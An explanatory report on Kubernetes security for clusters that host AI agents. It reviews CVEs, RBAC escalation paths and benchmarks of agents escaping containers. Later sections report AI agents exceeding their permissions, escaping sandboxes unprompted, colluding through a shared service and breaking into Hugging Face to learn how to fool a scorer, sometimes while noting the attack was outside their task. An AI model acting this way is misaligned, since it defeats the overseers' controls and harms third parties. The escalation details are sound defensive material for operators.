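The Kubernetes project estimated that more than 40% of clusters had ingress-nginx installed. It did not estimate how many of those an attacker could reach, but noted that a company's other cloud workloads can often connect to the pod network, and that people on its office network sometimes can too.

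CVE-2025-1974 is one of the worst flaws in this record for an operator who hosts agents, because the usual precautions would not have helped. An agent with no RBAC permissions, in a pod that met every rule of the Restricted level, could still reach the webhook over the pod network. Two less common precautions would probably have helped: making the webhook accept only authenticated requests, as the 2022 guidance had told operators to do, and using a network policy to keep the agent's pod from connecting to it. Least privilege for the controller would have reduced the damage, and few clusters need one program that can read every Secret.

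OSV's *CVE-2026-24514* (2026), published on 3 February, describes another flaw in the webhook, which let an attacker exhaust memory by sending it large requests. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24514* (2026) adds that this could stop the controller or leave its node without memory. The flaw scored 6.5. Lutra Security lists the fixed versions as 1.13.7 and 1.14.2, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-24514* gives the second as 1.14.3, so 1.14.3 is the safer choice.

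As of late August 2026, 21 of the 91 officially announced Kubernetes flaws were in ingress-nginx. Seven of the 21 came after CVE-2025-1974, and five of those have titles describing further injections of nginx settings. Fixing individual settings had not solved the underlying problem that users' text became part of a web server's configuration. In November 2025 the project announced that it would retire ingress-nginx and release no fixes after March 2026. Clusters that still run it remain open to any flaw found since.

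### Kyverno and its own credential

Policy engines also need broad permissions, because many rules depend on other objects in the cluster. Kyverno lets rule authors look up these objects and makes the requests with its own service account. Four flaws published in 2026 involved that account.

OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026), dated 27 January, gives the first a score of 9.9. A Kyverno policy that applied to only one Kubernetes namespace could make requests about any other, because Kyverno did not check that the requests stayed within the policy's own namespace. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22039*, anyone allowed to create such a policy could read other teams' settings, and also their Secrets if Kyverno's account had access. Versions 1.16.3 and 1.15.3 fix the flaw.

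That fix covered only one field. OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* describes the same mistake in the field that selects a ConfigMap. The flaw has a score of 7.7 and was fixed in version 1.17.2.

The other two flaws could leak Kyverno's token. OSV's *CVE-2026-40868* (2026), published on 21 April with a score of 8.1, reports that Kyverno attached the token to some outgoing requests unless the policy specified another credential. Version 1.16.4 fixed this. Averlon's *CVE-2026-41323* describes a very similar leak, with a score of 9.1, in policies that apply to the whole cluster. Kyverno did not check where it was sending the token. Versions 1.16.4, 1.17.2-rc1 and 1.18.0-rc1 fixed this leak. Because Kyverno's account can change webhook configurations, an attacker who stole the token could take over the cluster.

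These flaws were harder for an agent to exploit than CVE-2025-1974, since each depended on a policy's contents. An agent without permission to create Kyverno policies could not have exploited the first two directly. But a platform team might well let each group manage the policies in its own Kubernetes namespace, and an agent working for that group could inherit the permission. The agent's RBAC permissions would show only that it could write policies in that namespace, even though the flaw extended its access to the whole cluster.

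These risks don't justify running a cluster without admission rules. CVE-2025-1974 and the Kyverno flaws were all in add-on software with powerful credentials. This supports the Kubernetes project's advice to use rules inside the API server where possible, such as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which has no token to steal and no network address of its own.

### What admission cannot check

Admission controllers check an object when somebody creates or changes it. If an operator tightens the rules, a pod that is already running keeps its old settings until something replaces it. This matters for agents that run for weeks. Gatekeeper's audit can report such a pod, but the operator still has to remove it.

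Admission control also does not apply to the system calls of a running pod. When a pod is admitted, a rule can require a seccomp profile, and an operator can write a rule specifically for agents, for example to require a runtime with a separate kernel. But an agent in a pod that met every requirement of the Restricted level could still have exploited Copy Fail.

An agent that takes over its node no longer needs the API server's approval to run programs there. With root access, it can start any process directly, including one with all the privileges that Pod Security Admission would have refused.

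## API server authorization and roles that grant too much

To change anything beyond its own node, an agent usually needs the API server to accept its requests. A bug in the server's authorization code may cause it to accept a request it should refuse. The server may also apply its rules correctly when the rules grant too much, as Railway's API did with PocketOS's token. A software update fixes the bug, but an over-broad role remains after the update, and a scanner that checks only version numbers will not find the role.

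### Bugs in the API server

The most severe known flaw in the API server's access control is CVE-2018-1002105, which became public on 3 December 2018 and affected every version before 1.10.11, 1.11.5 and 1.12.3. The API server sometimes relays a connection to another server, such as a kubelet. According to the Kubernetes announcement, an attacker could use a crafted request to establish such a connection, then send arbitrary requests over it with the API server's credentials. OSV's *CVE-2018-1002105* (2018) attributes this to incorrect handling of error responses and gives the flaw a score of 9.8. That score is based on an attacker with no account, though Tenable's *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Publicly Disclosed (CVE-2018-1002105)* notes that the requester needed permission to open a connection.

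Two later, narrower bugs involved custom resources, which are object types that an operator or add-on defines. CVE-2019-11247 let users reach custom resources through the wrong scope, so permissions in one Kubernetes namespace could apply to a cluster-wide object. CVE-2022-3162 let users read custom resources without authorization. Exploiting either one required an account that already had some permissions. The Kubernetes project has fixed both bugs, which date from releases much older than the three it currently supports.

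Among the 91 entries in the official Kubernetes list, these three are the clearest cases of the API server giving an ordinary user something the user's roles did not cover. Of the three, only the 2018 flaw was critical. At least six entries, including that one, involve connections that the API server relays or redirects. No entry's title mentions the server evaluating a role incorrectly. Titles are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because RBAC rules can only grant permissions, so the server has no exceptions or priorities to resolve when it checks a request against them.

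### Controllers that act for somebody else

Many Kubernetes programs create objects on a user's behalf, using their own, more powerful accounts. If a user gets such a program to do something the user isn't allowed to do directly, the API server approves the request because the program's account has permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

CVE-2026-2270, announced on 24 September 2026, is a recent example in Kubernetes itself. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development, a user with write access to StatefulSets and ControllerRevisions (which store earlier versions of a workload) in one namespace could get the StatefulSet controller to create a pod in another. The flaw has a severity score of 5.9 and is fixed in versions 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 and 1.37.1. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch adds that the attacker would control the pod's whole specification,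 but that Kubernetes would delete the pod immediately unless the attacker could supply an identifier from the victim's namespace. An agent that sets up test databases might well have permission to create StatefulSets, but it would rarely need to write ControllerRevisions, which Kubernetes manages itself.

A 2025 flaw in another core controller was similar in severity. Kubernetes' *CVE-2025-13281* scores it 5.8 and says that authorized users could obtain information from unprotected services on the control plane's network. The flaw affected clusters that used an old built-in Portworx storage driver, which Kubernetes has disabled by default since version 1.31.

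Add-ons have had worse flaws of this kind. Capsule, which divides a cluster among tenants, runs its controller as cluster-admin. Before version 0.13.0, a tenant's administrator could use the controller to create objects that apply to the whole cluster, including roles and webhook configurations (NVD's *CVE-2026-22872 Detail*, which also describes the limits on the attack). In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73269* (2026) recorded a flaw in cluster-curator-controller with a severity score of 9.9. A user with access to one Kubernetes namespace could gain control across the cluster, including access to Secrets.

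*Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) measured how common this problem is among Operators, the Kubernetes add-ons that manage particular applications. Over 14% of the Operators it examined potentially let a user cross from one namespace into another. By the time the paper was submitted, developers had confirmed eight of the reports and seven had received CVEs, affecting vendors that included Red Hat and NVIDIA. Most of the 14% were still unconfirmed, but the confirmed cases show that an agent can sometimes reach more than its own role permits. A full review would also cover the accounts of every controller that acts on objects the agent can write.

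### Permissions that amount to more than their names

Kubernetes stops users from creating roles with more rights than they have themselves, but several permissions let users bypass this limit. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns about the following.

| Permission | Why it is powerful |
|---|---|
| Listing or watching Secrets | The API server's reply contains the Secrets' contents, so this is as good as permission to read each one. |
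| Creating pods, or objects that create pods | A pod can use the Secrets and storage in its Kubernetes namespace and run as any service account there. |
| Creating persistent volumes | A volume can point to the node's own file system, where other workloads' data and the kubelet's credential are stored. |
| Access to `nodes/proxy` | The holder can run commands in every pod on the nodes that the permission covers. |
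| The `escalate` action on roles | The holder can write a role with more rights than they have. |
| The `bind` action on roles | The holder can attach a role that contains rights they lack. |
| The `impersonate` action | The holder can act as another user, with that user's rights. |
| Requesting and approving client certificates | A new certificate can carry any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component. |
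| Creating service account tokens | The holder can obtain a working credential for an existing service account. |
| Changing webhook configurations | A webhook can read any object that the cluster admits, and a mutating webhook can also alter it. |
| Changing a Kubernetes namespace's labels | Labels can determine which pod security level and which network policies apply. |

Some of these permissions are obviously administrative, and few operators would give an agent `impersonate`, but creating pods and listing Secrets look like ordinary work. The guide also advises against wildcard permissions. A wildcard covers every type of object in the cluster, including types added later, so an agent's access can grow when an operator installs new software.

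The service account `coder` from the earlier example can create pods in the namespace `agents`. Suppose it cannot read Secrets and has no permissions in `production`. A release tool also runs in `agents`, under a service account called `deployer` that can change workloads in `production`. The agent can request a pod that runs as `deployer`, and RBAC will allow it because RBAC checks only whether `coder` can create pods in `agents`. The safeguard on roles does not apply because no role has changed. Pod Security Admission would not block the pod either, since even its Restricted level does not limit which service account a pod uses.

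In effect, `coder` has its own permissions plus those of every service account in `agents`. The guide recommends treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. The simplest remedy is to move `deployer` to another namespace and keep only what the agent may use in `agents`. An operator who can't do that could write an admission rule that limits which service accounts the agent's pods can use, but the rule has to cover every type of object that can create a pod.

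### A read permission that can run commands

Monitoring tools often have the `nodes/proxy` permission because they collect metrics from each node's kubelet. The kubelet can also run commands inside containers, and for years this permission covered nearly everything the kubelet offered. Giving monitoring tools only the read version seemed like a sensible precaution.

In January 2026 a security researcher showed that the read version of the permission lets its holder run commands in any pod on the nodes they can reach. The Kubernetes project has since confirmed this, explaining that the kubelet authorizes one type of connection as a read and doesn't check again before running a command. These requests also bypass the audit log and admission control. The project had closed the researcher's report as working as intended, but it strengthened the warning in its documentation at the end of January.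 Dozens of widely used installation packages include the permission in their default configuration.

The project had already been working on a replacement. Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024) splits the `nodes/proxy` permission into narrower ones, so that a monitoring tool can read a node's measurements without being able to run anything. This feature became stable in version 1.36, and operators cannot turn it off. However, if a request fails the narrower check, the kubelet still accepts the old permission so that existing tools keep working. Upgrading therefore means monitoring tools no longer need the broad grant, but it does not remove the grant from tools that already have it. The project says it may eventually deprecate `nodes/proxy` for monitoring.

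The project's decision is defensible, because its documentation had long described `nodes/proxy` as powerful and many tools would stop working if the read version allowed less. But an operator who sees a read permission will reasonably assume that it only allows reading. The project does not count this as a vulnerability, so the official list has no CVE for it, and scanners that rely on CVEs will not report it.

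An agent is unlikely to need the `nodes/proxy` permission for its own work. It is more likely to get that permission by taking over a node and using the token of a monitoring tool that runs there.

### Powerful credentials on every node

Monitoring and networking tools usually run as a DaemonSet, which places a copy of a pod on every node. Each copy has a token for the same service account. NodeRestriction doesn't restrict these tokens. For example, a role assigned to a storage driver contributed to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

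Palo Alto Networks' *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (May 2022) examined how widely popular platforms spread powerful credentials in this way, covering managed services, distributions and common add-ons. The company's Prisma Cloud team reported that every node held privileged credentials in 62.5% of the platforms. In half, one container escape was enough to take over the whole cluster. The 62.5% figure suggests that the sample was probably only eight platforms, in which case a single platform changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. But the sample included the managed services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which many companies use.

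These figures are out of date. Unit 42's follow-up, *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms*, reported that every platform in the study had dealt with the problem, most by default and one through an optional add-on. The easiest fix was to remove unneeded permissions. For example, the DaemonSet for Cilium, a networking add-on, turned out not to need permission to delete pods. Red Hat rewrote a function in OpenShift so that the platform's networking software no longer needed permission to update nodes. Google moved some tasks from a DaemonSet to the control plane so that the powerful credential was no longer on every node.

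Amazon and Microsoft had a harder problem, because each had a DaemonSet whose pods needed to update the node they ran on. RBAC cannot restrict each pod to updating its own node, so every pod in the DaemonSet had permission to update all nodes, and an intruder could use one pod's token to steer other workloads onto a compromised node. Amazon added an admission webhook that stops its DaemonSet from changing taints. Microsoft's DaemonSet had to change taints, so its webhook works like NodeRestriction for that one DaemonSet. It checks which pod sent the request and rejects updates to any node except the one that pod runs on. This works only because newer service account tokens include the name of the pod they belong to.

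Unit 42 gave three reasons the broad grants became common. Early clusters were so open that nobody worried much about roles, some permissions cover too many operations, and others look less dangerous than they are. For instance, permission to update a pod's status can let the holder delete certain pods. None of these reasons is specific to the platforms in the study, and Unit 42 warned that third-party add-ons might bring the problem back.

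Later research supports that warning. Yang and colleagues (2023) studied third-party applications for Kubernetes and found that many had critical permissions they didn't need. An attacker who had taken over a worker node could use these to gain control of the cluster. The study also found that an attacker could combine excess permissions from several applications, so an operator who reviews each application separately could approve every one and still have an unsafe cluster.

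In a newer study, *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) analysed RBAC bindings in more than 65,000 clusters in use, rather than in the software that vendors ship. They looked for dangerous permissions granted to three built-in Kubernetes identities, which cover anonymous callers, all unauthenticated callers and all authenticated callers. The third matters most for agents because it includes every service account. An agent therefore receives any permissions granted to that group, even if its operator has never given it a role. An audit that lists only the bindings that name the agent's own account would miss these permissions.

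### Flaws left open by design

CVE-2020-8554, public since 7 December 2020, affects every version of Kubernetes. It concerns Services, which give groups of pods a stable network address. Anyone who can create a Service can list extra addresses for it in the `externalIPs` field, and Kubernetes does not check whether those addresses belong to somebody else. Allclair (2020), in *CVE-2020-8554*, warned that a user who could create or edit Services and pods might be able to intercept traffic from other pods or from nodes. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8554* (2021) gives the vulnerability a score of 6.3.

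Allclair described this as a design flaw that the project could not mitigate without user-facing changes. The field worked as designed, but it dates from a time when, the Kubernetes project now says, the API assumed "that every user in the cluster is fully trusted". No patch could distinguish a legitimate claim to an address from a malicious one, because the cluster keeps no record of who owns each address.

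The project first responded with an optional admission controller, DenyServiceExternalIPs, which blocks use of the `externalIPs` field. *KEP-2200* justified building the controller into Kubernetes by estimating that 99% of users would never need the field. Since version 1.21 the project has recommended that everyone disable the field, but it left the controller off by default because turning it on would have been too disruptive. As a result, most users remained exposed by a feature they didn't need unless they blocked it themselves.

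In 2026 Kubernetes decided to remove `externalIPs`. According to *KEP-5707* (2026), the project considered keeping the field with its own permission and a check on addresses, but rejected this as a lot of work on something that already had better alternatives. The proposal also calls the security problems "inherent to the design". Kubernetes has warned anyone who uses the field since version 1.36. It will turn the field off by default no earlier than version 1.40 and remove it no earlier than 1.43. The next release, 1.38, is due on 16 December 2026, according to Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*. The project expects the two remaining steps to take about a year each, which puts full removal in 2028 or later, more than seven years after the disclosure.

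Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) names three more flaws that the project will not fix.

| Flaw | CVSS | What it allows | Why it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-8561 | 4.1 | Someone who can configure an admission webhook can redirect the API server's requests into private networks | A fix would break ordinary web behaviour that other software relies on |
| CVE-2020-8562 | 3.1 | A user can bypass limits on the addresses that the API server connects to, because the server looks up an address again after checking it | A fix would break networks in which one name has several or changing addresses |
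| CVE-2021-25740 | 3.1 | A user who can write certain network objects can direct outside traffic to pods in another Kubernetes namespace | Many networking tools use the feature |

For years, the public records for these three flaws wrongly listed a fixed version, so scanners could report a vulnerable cluster as safe. The project announced that it would correct the records on 1 June 2026 and warned that scanners might then find flaws they had previously missed.

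A cluster's age also affects its exposure to CVE-2021-25740. The default editor and administrator roles don't include the permission needed to exploit it in clusters created with version 1.22 or later, but they may still include it in clusters upgraded from an older version. Two clusters running the same release can therefore give an agent different permissions under a role with the same name.

Operators can protect a cluster from its agents without waiting for the Kubernetes project to act. Few agents need to configure webhooks, connect through the API server's proxy or write the network objects involved in CVE-2021-25740, so operators can usually withhold those permissions. Permission to create Services is harder to withhold, because a coding agent may need a Service to test a web application. An operator who grants it should turn on DenyServiceExternalIPs, which disrupts nothing in a cluster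 that doesn't use the externalIPs field.

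## SandboxEscapeBench: AI agents tested against containers

An over-broad role helps a probing agent only if the agent notices it and knows how to use it. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how often agents exploit such mistakes, and reported the results in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026). In one task, the agent has a service account that can create pods, much like `coder` in the earlier example, and nothing stops it from requesting a privileged pod. The two strongest models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reached the host in all five of their attempts.

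OpenAI had reported similar behavior in 2024, when its o1 model found a misconfigured Docker interface on the host during a hacking test and used it to start containers and read protected files.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

Each task places an agent in a container or pod with one known, deliberate weakness. Four tasks concern orchestration, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. Ten of the 18 use flaws with CVEs from 2016 to 2024, including Dirty Pipe and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. The other eight use configuration errors, such as a privileged container or one that can write to a directory on the host.

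The container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as its host. A file outside the container holds a short text, and a run succeeds only if the agent submits that exact text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, isolated from the researchers' computers. The researchers confirmed that every task had a working solution.

The agent gets a command line, as root in most tasks, and a network connection but no search tool. Its instructions explain that it is in a container, that it should escape, and that it is "permitted to do anything necessary to complete the challenge". They do not mention which weakness the container has. Each model had five runs at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

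A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional experienced in container escapes would need. Level 1 tasks take under ten minutes and level 5 tasks take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two levels of each other.

### What the first models could do

GPT-5 succeeded in 0.50 of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.49, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, in 0.18. Many runs cost about one dollar. The two leaders solved every task at levels 1 and 2 each time. At level 3 they both succeeded in 0.40 of runs, and Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5. (Their full results do include two for Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. The same model had found an unintended shortcut in that task during development, which may explain the discrepancy.)

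At level 3, both models succeeded in nearly every run on the same three tasks and failed every run on the other four, so the average of 0.40 is not the chance that an agent gets through any given hole. Five attempts is also a small sample, since five failures are still consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%.

The kind of weakness predicts success better than the experts' difficulty ratings do. The table shows how many of the runs in the full results succeeded. The results for the last four models come from a later round with a higher token limit.

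| Model | Tokens per run, at most | Configuration errors (8 tasks) | Published flaws (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 16 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 |
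| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 |

By late 2025 the best models could exploit almost any of these configuration errors, and even Haiku exploited four of the eight at least once. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes such errors as common in practice, especially in developer tools and quickly built prototypes.

They are also among the easiest weaknesses to prevent in Kubernetes. Seven of the eight involve container settings that the Baseline pod security level forbids. To exploit the eighth, the over-broad role, the agent has to create a pod that Baseline would reject. Enforcing Baseline in every namespace the agent can use would block all eight.

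The paper's later update gives 56% for Opus 4.5 without explaining the change from 0.49. In the full results, the model succeeded in 44 of 90 planned runs (49%) and solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once (56%), so the two figures appear to measure different things.

Some low scores reflect a model's willingness as well as its ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect a change in training but could not identify the cause. In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failed runs and used refusal language in about 46% of all runs, often asking for proof of authorization. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. An operator should not rely on a model's reluctance, because rewording the request may change how the agent behaves.

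### Hints and token budgets

Marchand and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 after telling them the type of weakness or the CVE they were facing. In short runs, below about 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models considerably. In longer runs, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learns more about its surroundings when it explores unguided, and that a hint may narrow its search too early.

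Finding the weakness was a large part of the work for a model like Opus 4.5. A public advisory makes that easier for any agent that can read it, and a program in a container can normally see which kernel version it is running on. The risk from an unpatched flaw therefore probably rises on the day of disclosure, even if nobody has published an exploit. An operator's own vulnerability scan is an even better hint because it lists exactly what is unpatched, so it should not be in a repository or ticket system that the agent can read. GPT-5's results suggest that secrecy gives limited protection, since the model did about as well without the hint in long runs.

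Success also rose with the number of tokens, roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here b is the gain from ten times as many tokens. Because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, halving an agent's budget takes away only about 30% of b. A token limit is therefore a weak control unless it is very tight, and a limit that tight also stops the agent from doing its job.

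This relation holds for the average across tasks, but individual weaknesses can depart from it. On one task, all successful runs used a similar number of tokens, so a run needed a certain minimum length. On another, token use varied widely among successful runs, which suggests that several short attempts could work as well as a long one. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at a given budget does not show that a weakness is safe. Limits on session length would also do little to stop an agent that can start many sessions.

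Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages. A person reviewing an agent's activity once an hour would probably see the escape only after it had happened.

### Escape routes that nobody had planted

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models reached the file by four unintended routes. Two relied on default credentials the researchers had left in the virtual machine. In the other two, an old kernel chosen for one flaw also contained another that was easier to exploit. The researchers closed all four routes.

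AISI said that gaps like these appear in container setups "even when designed by security-conscious teams". These gaps were genuine mistakes, so in one respect they are better evidence about ordinary clusters than the planned tasks are. They also show that an agent might use weaknesses missing from a list of known ones. But there were only four, in test environments that included deliberately outdated software, so they don't show how often operators make such mistakes.

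*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment has to be more secure than the software being tested, since an agent may find it easier to escape the container than to find a subtle flaw in that software. A cluster has the same problem if, for example, a node accepts a default password over the network.

### Mythos Preview solves every task

AISI announced the benchmark on 23 March 2026. Within two months of publication, the researchers had to update the paper because Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, had solved all 18 tasks at least once. It succeeded in 84% of its runs. Opus 4.5, released less than five months before that announcement, had solved 10 tasks.

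Part of the difference comes from the token limit, which rose from 2.5 million to 100 million. But Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also had the higher limit and solved only 14 or 15 tasks each, so the limit alone does not explain the result.

Mythos Preview succeeded in only 30% of runs at level 4, but 87% at level 5. The other three newer models failed every level 4 run. Both level 4 tasks involve old Kubernetes flaws, but two tasks are too few to show that orchestration flaws are harder for agents in general. Tasks that take a person longer are apparently not always harder for a model.

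The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures. Agents had usually broken their own environment while trying an exploit, often early in the run. Nobody can tell how many of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, and the crashes also make it unclear whether extra tokens stop helping on hard tasks.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, they argue, it would attract attention in a real deployment and end the agent's activity. This may be optimistic for Kubernetes, which restarts failed containers by default, and a busy operator could mistake the crash for an ordinary fault. A failed escape can also do damage. Of the 75 crashes the researchers identified in the longer runs, 18 made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. On a shared node, a similar crash would interrupt every other pod.

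### From planted holes to real clusters

The chance that an agent escapes through a known weakness is the chance that the weakness is present multiplied by the chance that the agent can find and use it. SandboxEscapeBench measures only the second, because every container in it has a weakness by design.

Suppose one of an operator's 50 nodes has a configuration error like those in the benchmark. An agent that can exploit the error almost every time has about a 2% chance of escaping through it if placed on a random node. A more capable model cannot raise that chance much, but the operator can reduce it to zero by fixing the node. For published flaws, the agent's ability still mattered in early 2026, though much less with Mythos Preview than with late-2025 models.

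The results show the danger of leaving a known vulnerability open, but they give little information about a fully patched cluster. Software makers had fixed all ten of the published flaws by the end of January 2024. Two of the kernel tasks ran versions of Linux from 2016, and at least one ran without seccomp, which has blocked several more recent kernel exploits. AISI reported that every successful escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public. Models may also have learned published exploits for these old flaws during training, which would make the flaws easier to exploit than newly disclosed ones.

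The researchers also did not monitor the containers or run intrusion detection, so the agents had no reason to hide. An agent that breaks its own sandbox is fairly conspicuous, and a well-monitored cluster would probably catch some of these attempts. AISI has since strengthened monitoring in its own tests. In August 2026, it reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people, outside the scope of their task. It paused its highest-risk evaluations and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access before resuming.

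Other features of the test make agents look weaker than they could be. The agents had no web search or lasting memory, and they worked through a simple program. Marchand and colleagues expect that a more sophisticated design might do better.

The SandboxEscapeBench paper recommends that developers treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. This goes somewhat beyond its results, which show that badly configured or outdated containers fail. The case for a stronger boundary rests more on the record of new kernel flaws and on guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a virtual machine as the bare minimum. SandboxEscapeBench excludes escapes from virtual machines, although the separate benchmark *AgentEscapeBench* includes some. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only six papers on escape and adversarial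 benchmarks, and not all of them test whether an agent can break out of a container.

### Would an agent try without being told to?

SandboxEscapeBench instructs agents to escape, so it does not show how often they would do so during ordinary work. Anthropic's Siren evaluation, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), tests this with more recent models. It gives them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

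According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, the evaluation uses 26 weakened environments and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask or authorize the model to leave the sandbox. Anthropic separately counts cases in which a model used outside resources without reasonable authorization. The rate was 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better.

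Anthropic designed these scenarios to be tempting and turned off the safeguards in its products, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Still, the figures suggest that operators should expect some agents to look beyond their sandbox when a task is hard to finish, even without hostile instructions.

Clear instructions help more than the PocketOS case might suggest. Describing the sandbox and its rules, and telling the model to stop and report when it lacks a permission, reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. At 2%, a company whose agents met 1,000 such situations would still see about 20 attempts, and whether each succeeded would depend on whether someone had fixed the hole. Anthropic cautions that these measures do not replace correct configuration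 and patching.

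## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents crossed several of these boundaries in a real company's production systems without being told to. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark described earlier, with some safeguards off so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents got onto the internet through an internal service that they shared, and broke into Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), the agents reached customer content in five datasets, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

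Most of the evidence about the controls comes from the two companies. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its key findings. A trackr.live article, drafted by AI and reviewed by a person, goes through Hugging Face's timeline control by control.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also conducted an outside investigation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They studied how the agents behaved and did not check OpenAI's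 account of its security.

### What the agents wanted

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

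Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was instead to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already work out the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

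Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and went ahead anyway.

### The evaluation network

OpenAI ran each agent in a container and controlled its network access separately. The network rules were meant to keep agents off the internet while letting them install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

One agent gained root on the virtual machine beneath its container and tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. Artifactory had internet access because it had to fetch packages, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them send requests through it.

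*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) emphasizes the design more than those flaws. Many agents shared an Artifactory credential that let them write as well as read. They could therefore leave each other messages without exploiting anything, and one agent's discovery became available to the rest.

OpenAI had already tried to repair this boundary. After agents took administrator rights over Artifactory and overloaded it, the company took the service offline on 5 July. It removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes it knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They also set up a new message board, using only the minimal access that installing packages requires. Despite the repairs, the service still connected every agent to the others and to the internet.

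### The worker pod and the node's cloud identity

Hugging Face's dataset workers are pods that open files its users upload. If somebody takes over a worker, the pod boundary should confine them to that worker's files and permissions. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in how workers read datasets, and OpenAI's investigation found that they ran code on 41 workers.

According to trackr.live, the agents rarely needed another software flaw after gaining this foothold. The isolation between the container and the kernel may therefore have held at first, but it protected little because the worker's environment contained production credentials and the worker could also obtain the identity of the node it ran on.

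Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where software on a machine can fetch credentials for that machine's identity. In Hugging Face's clusters, the API server also accepted these credentials as the node's. Only software that manages the node should have had them, but Hugging Face's network settings let ordinary pods reach the metadata service too, so an agent could act as the node without escaping its container.

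Some evidence suggests that the limits on a node's identity then worked. In one case OpenAI describes, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent with a node's credential could read the records of that node and its pod, but could not list objects more widely or read Secrets. OpenAI doesn't name the control that blocked these requests, but the result is consistent with the Node authorizer, which limits a node to the objects its own pods use.

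### Token issue, RBAC and admission

A node may request service account tokens only for the pods it runs, which should stop it from obtaining the identities of workloads on other nodes. At Hugging Face, the agents used a node's identity to get tokens for a storage driver, which attaches storage volumes to pods. Such drivers normally run on every node, so the rule probably allowed these requests.

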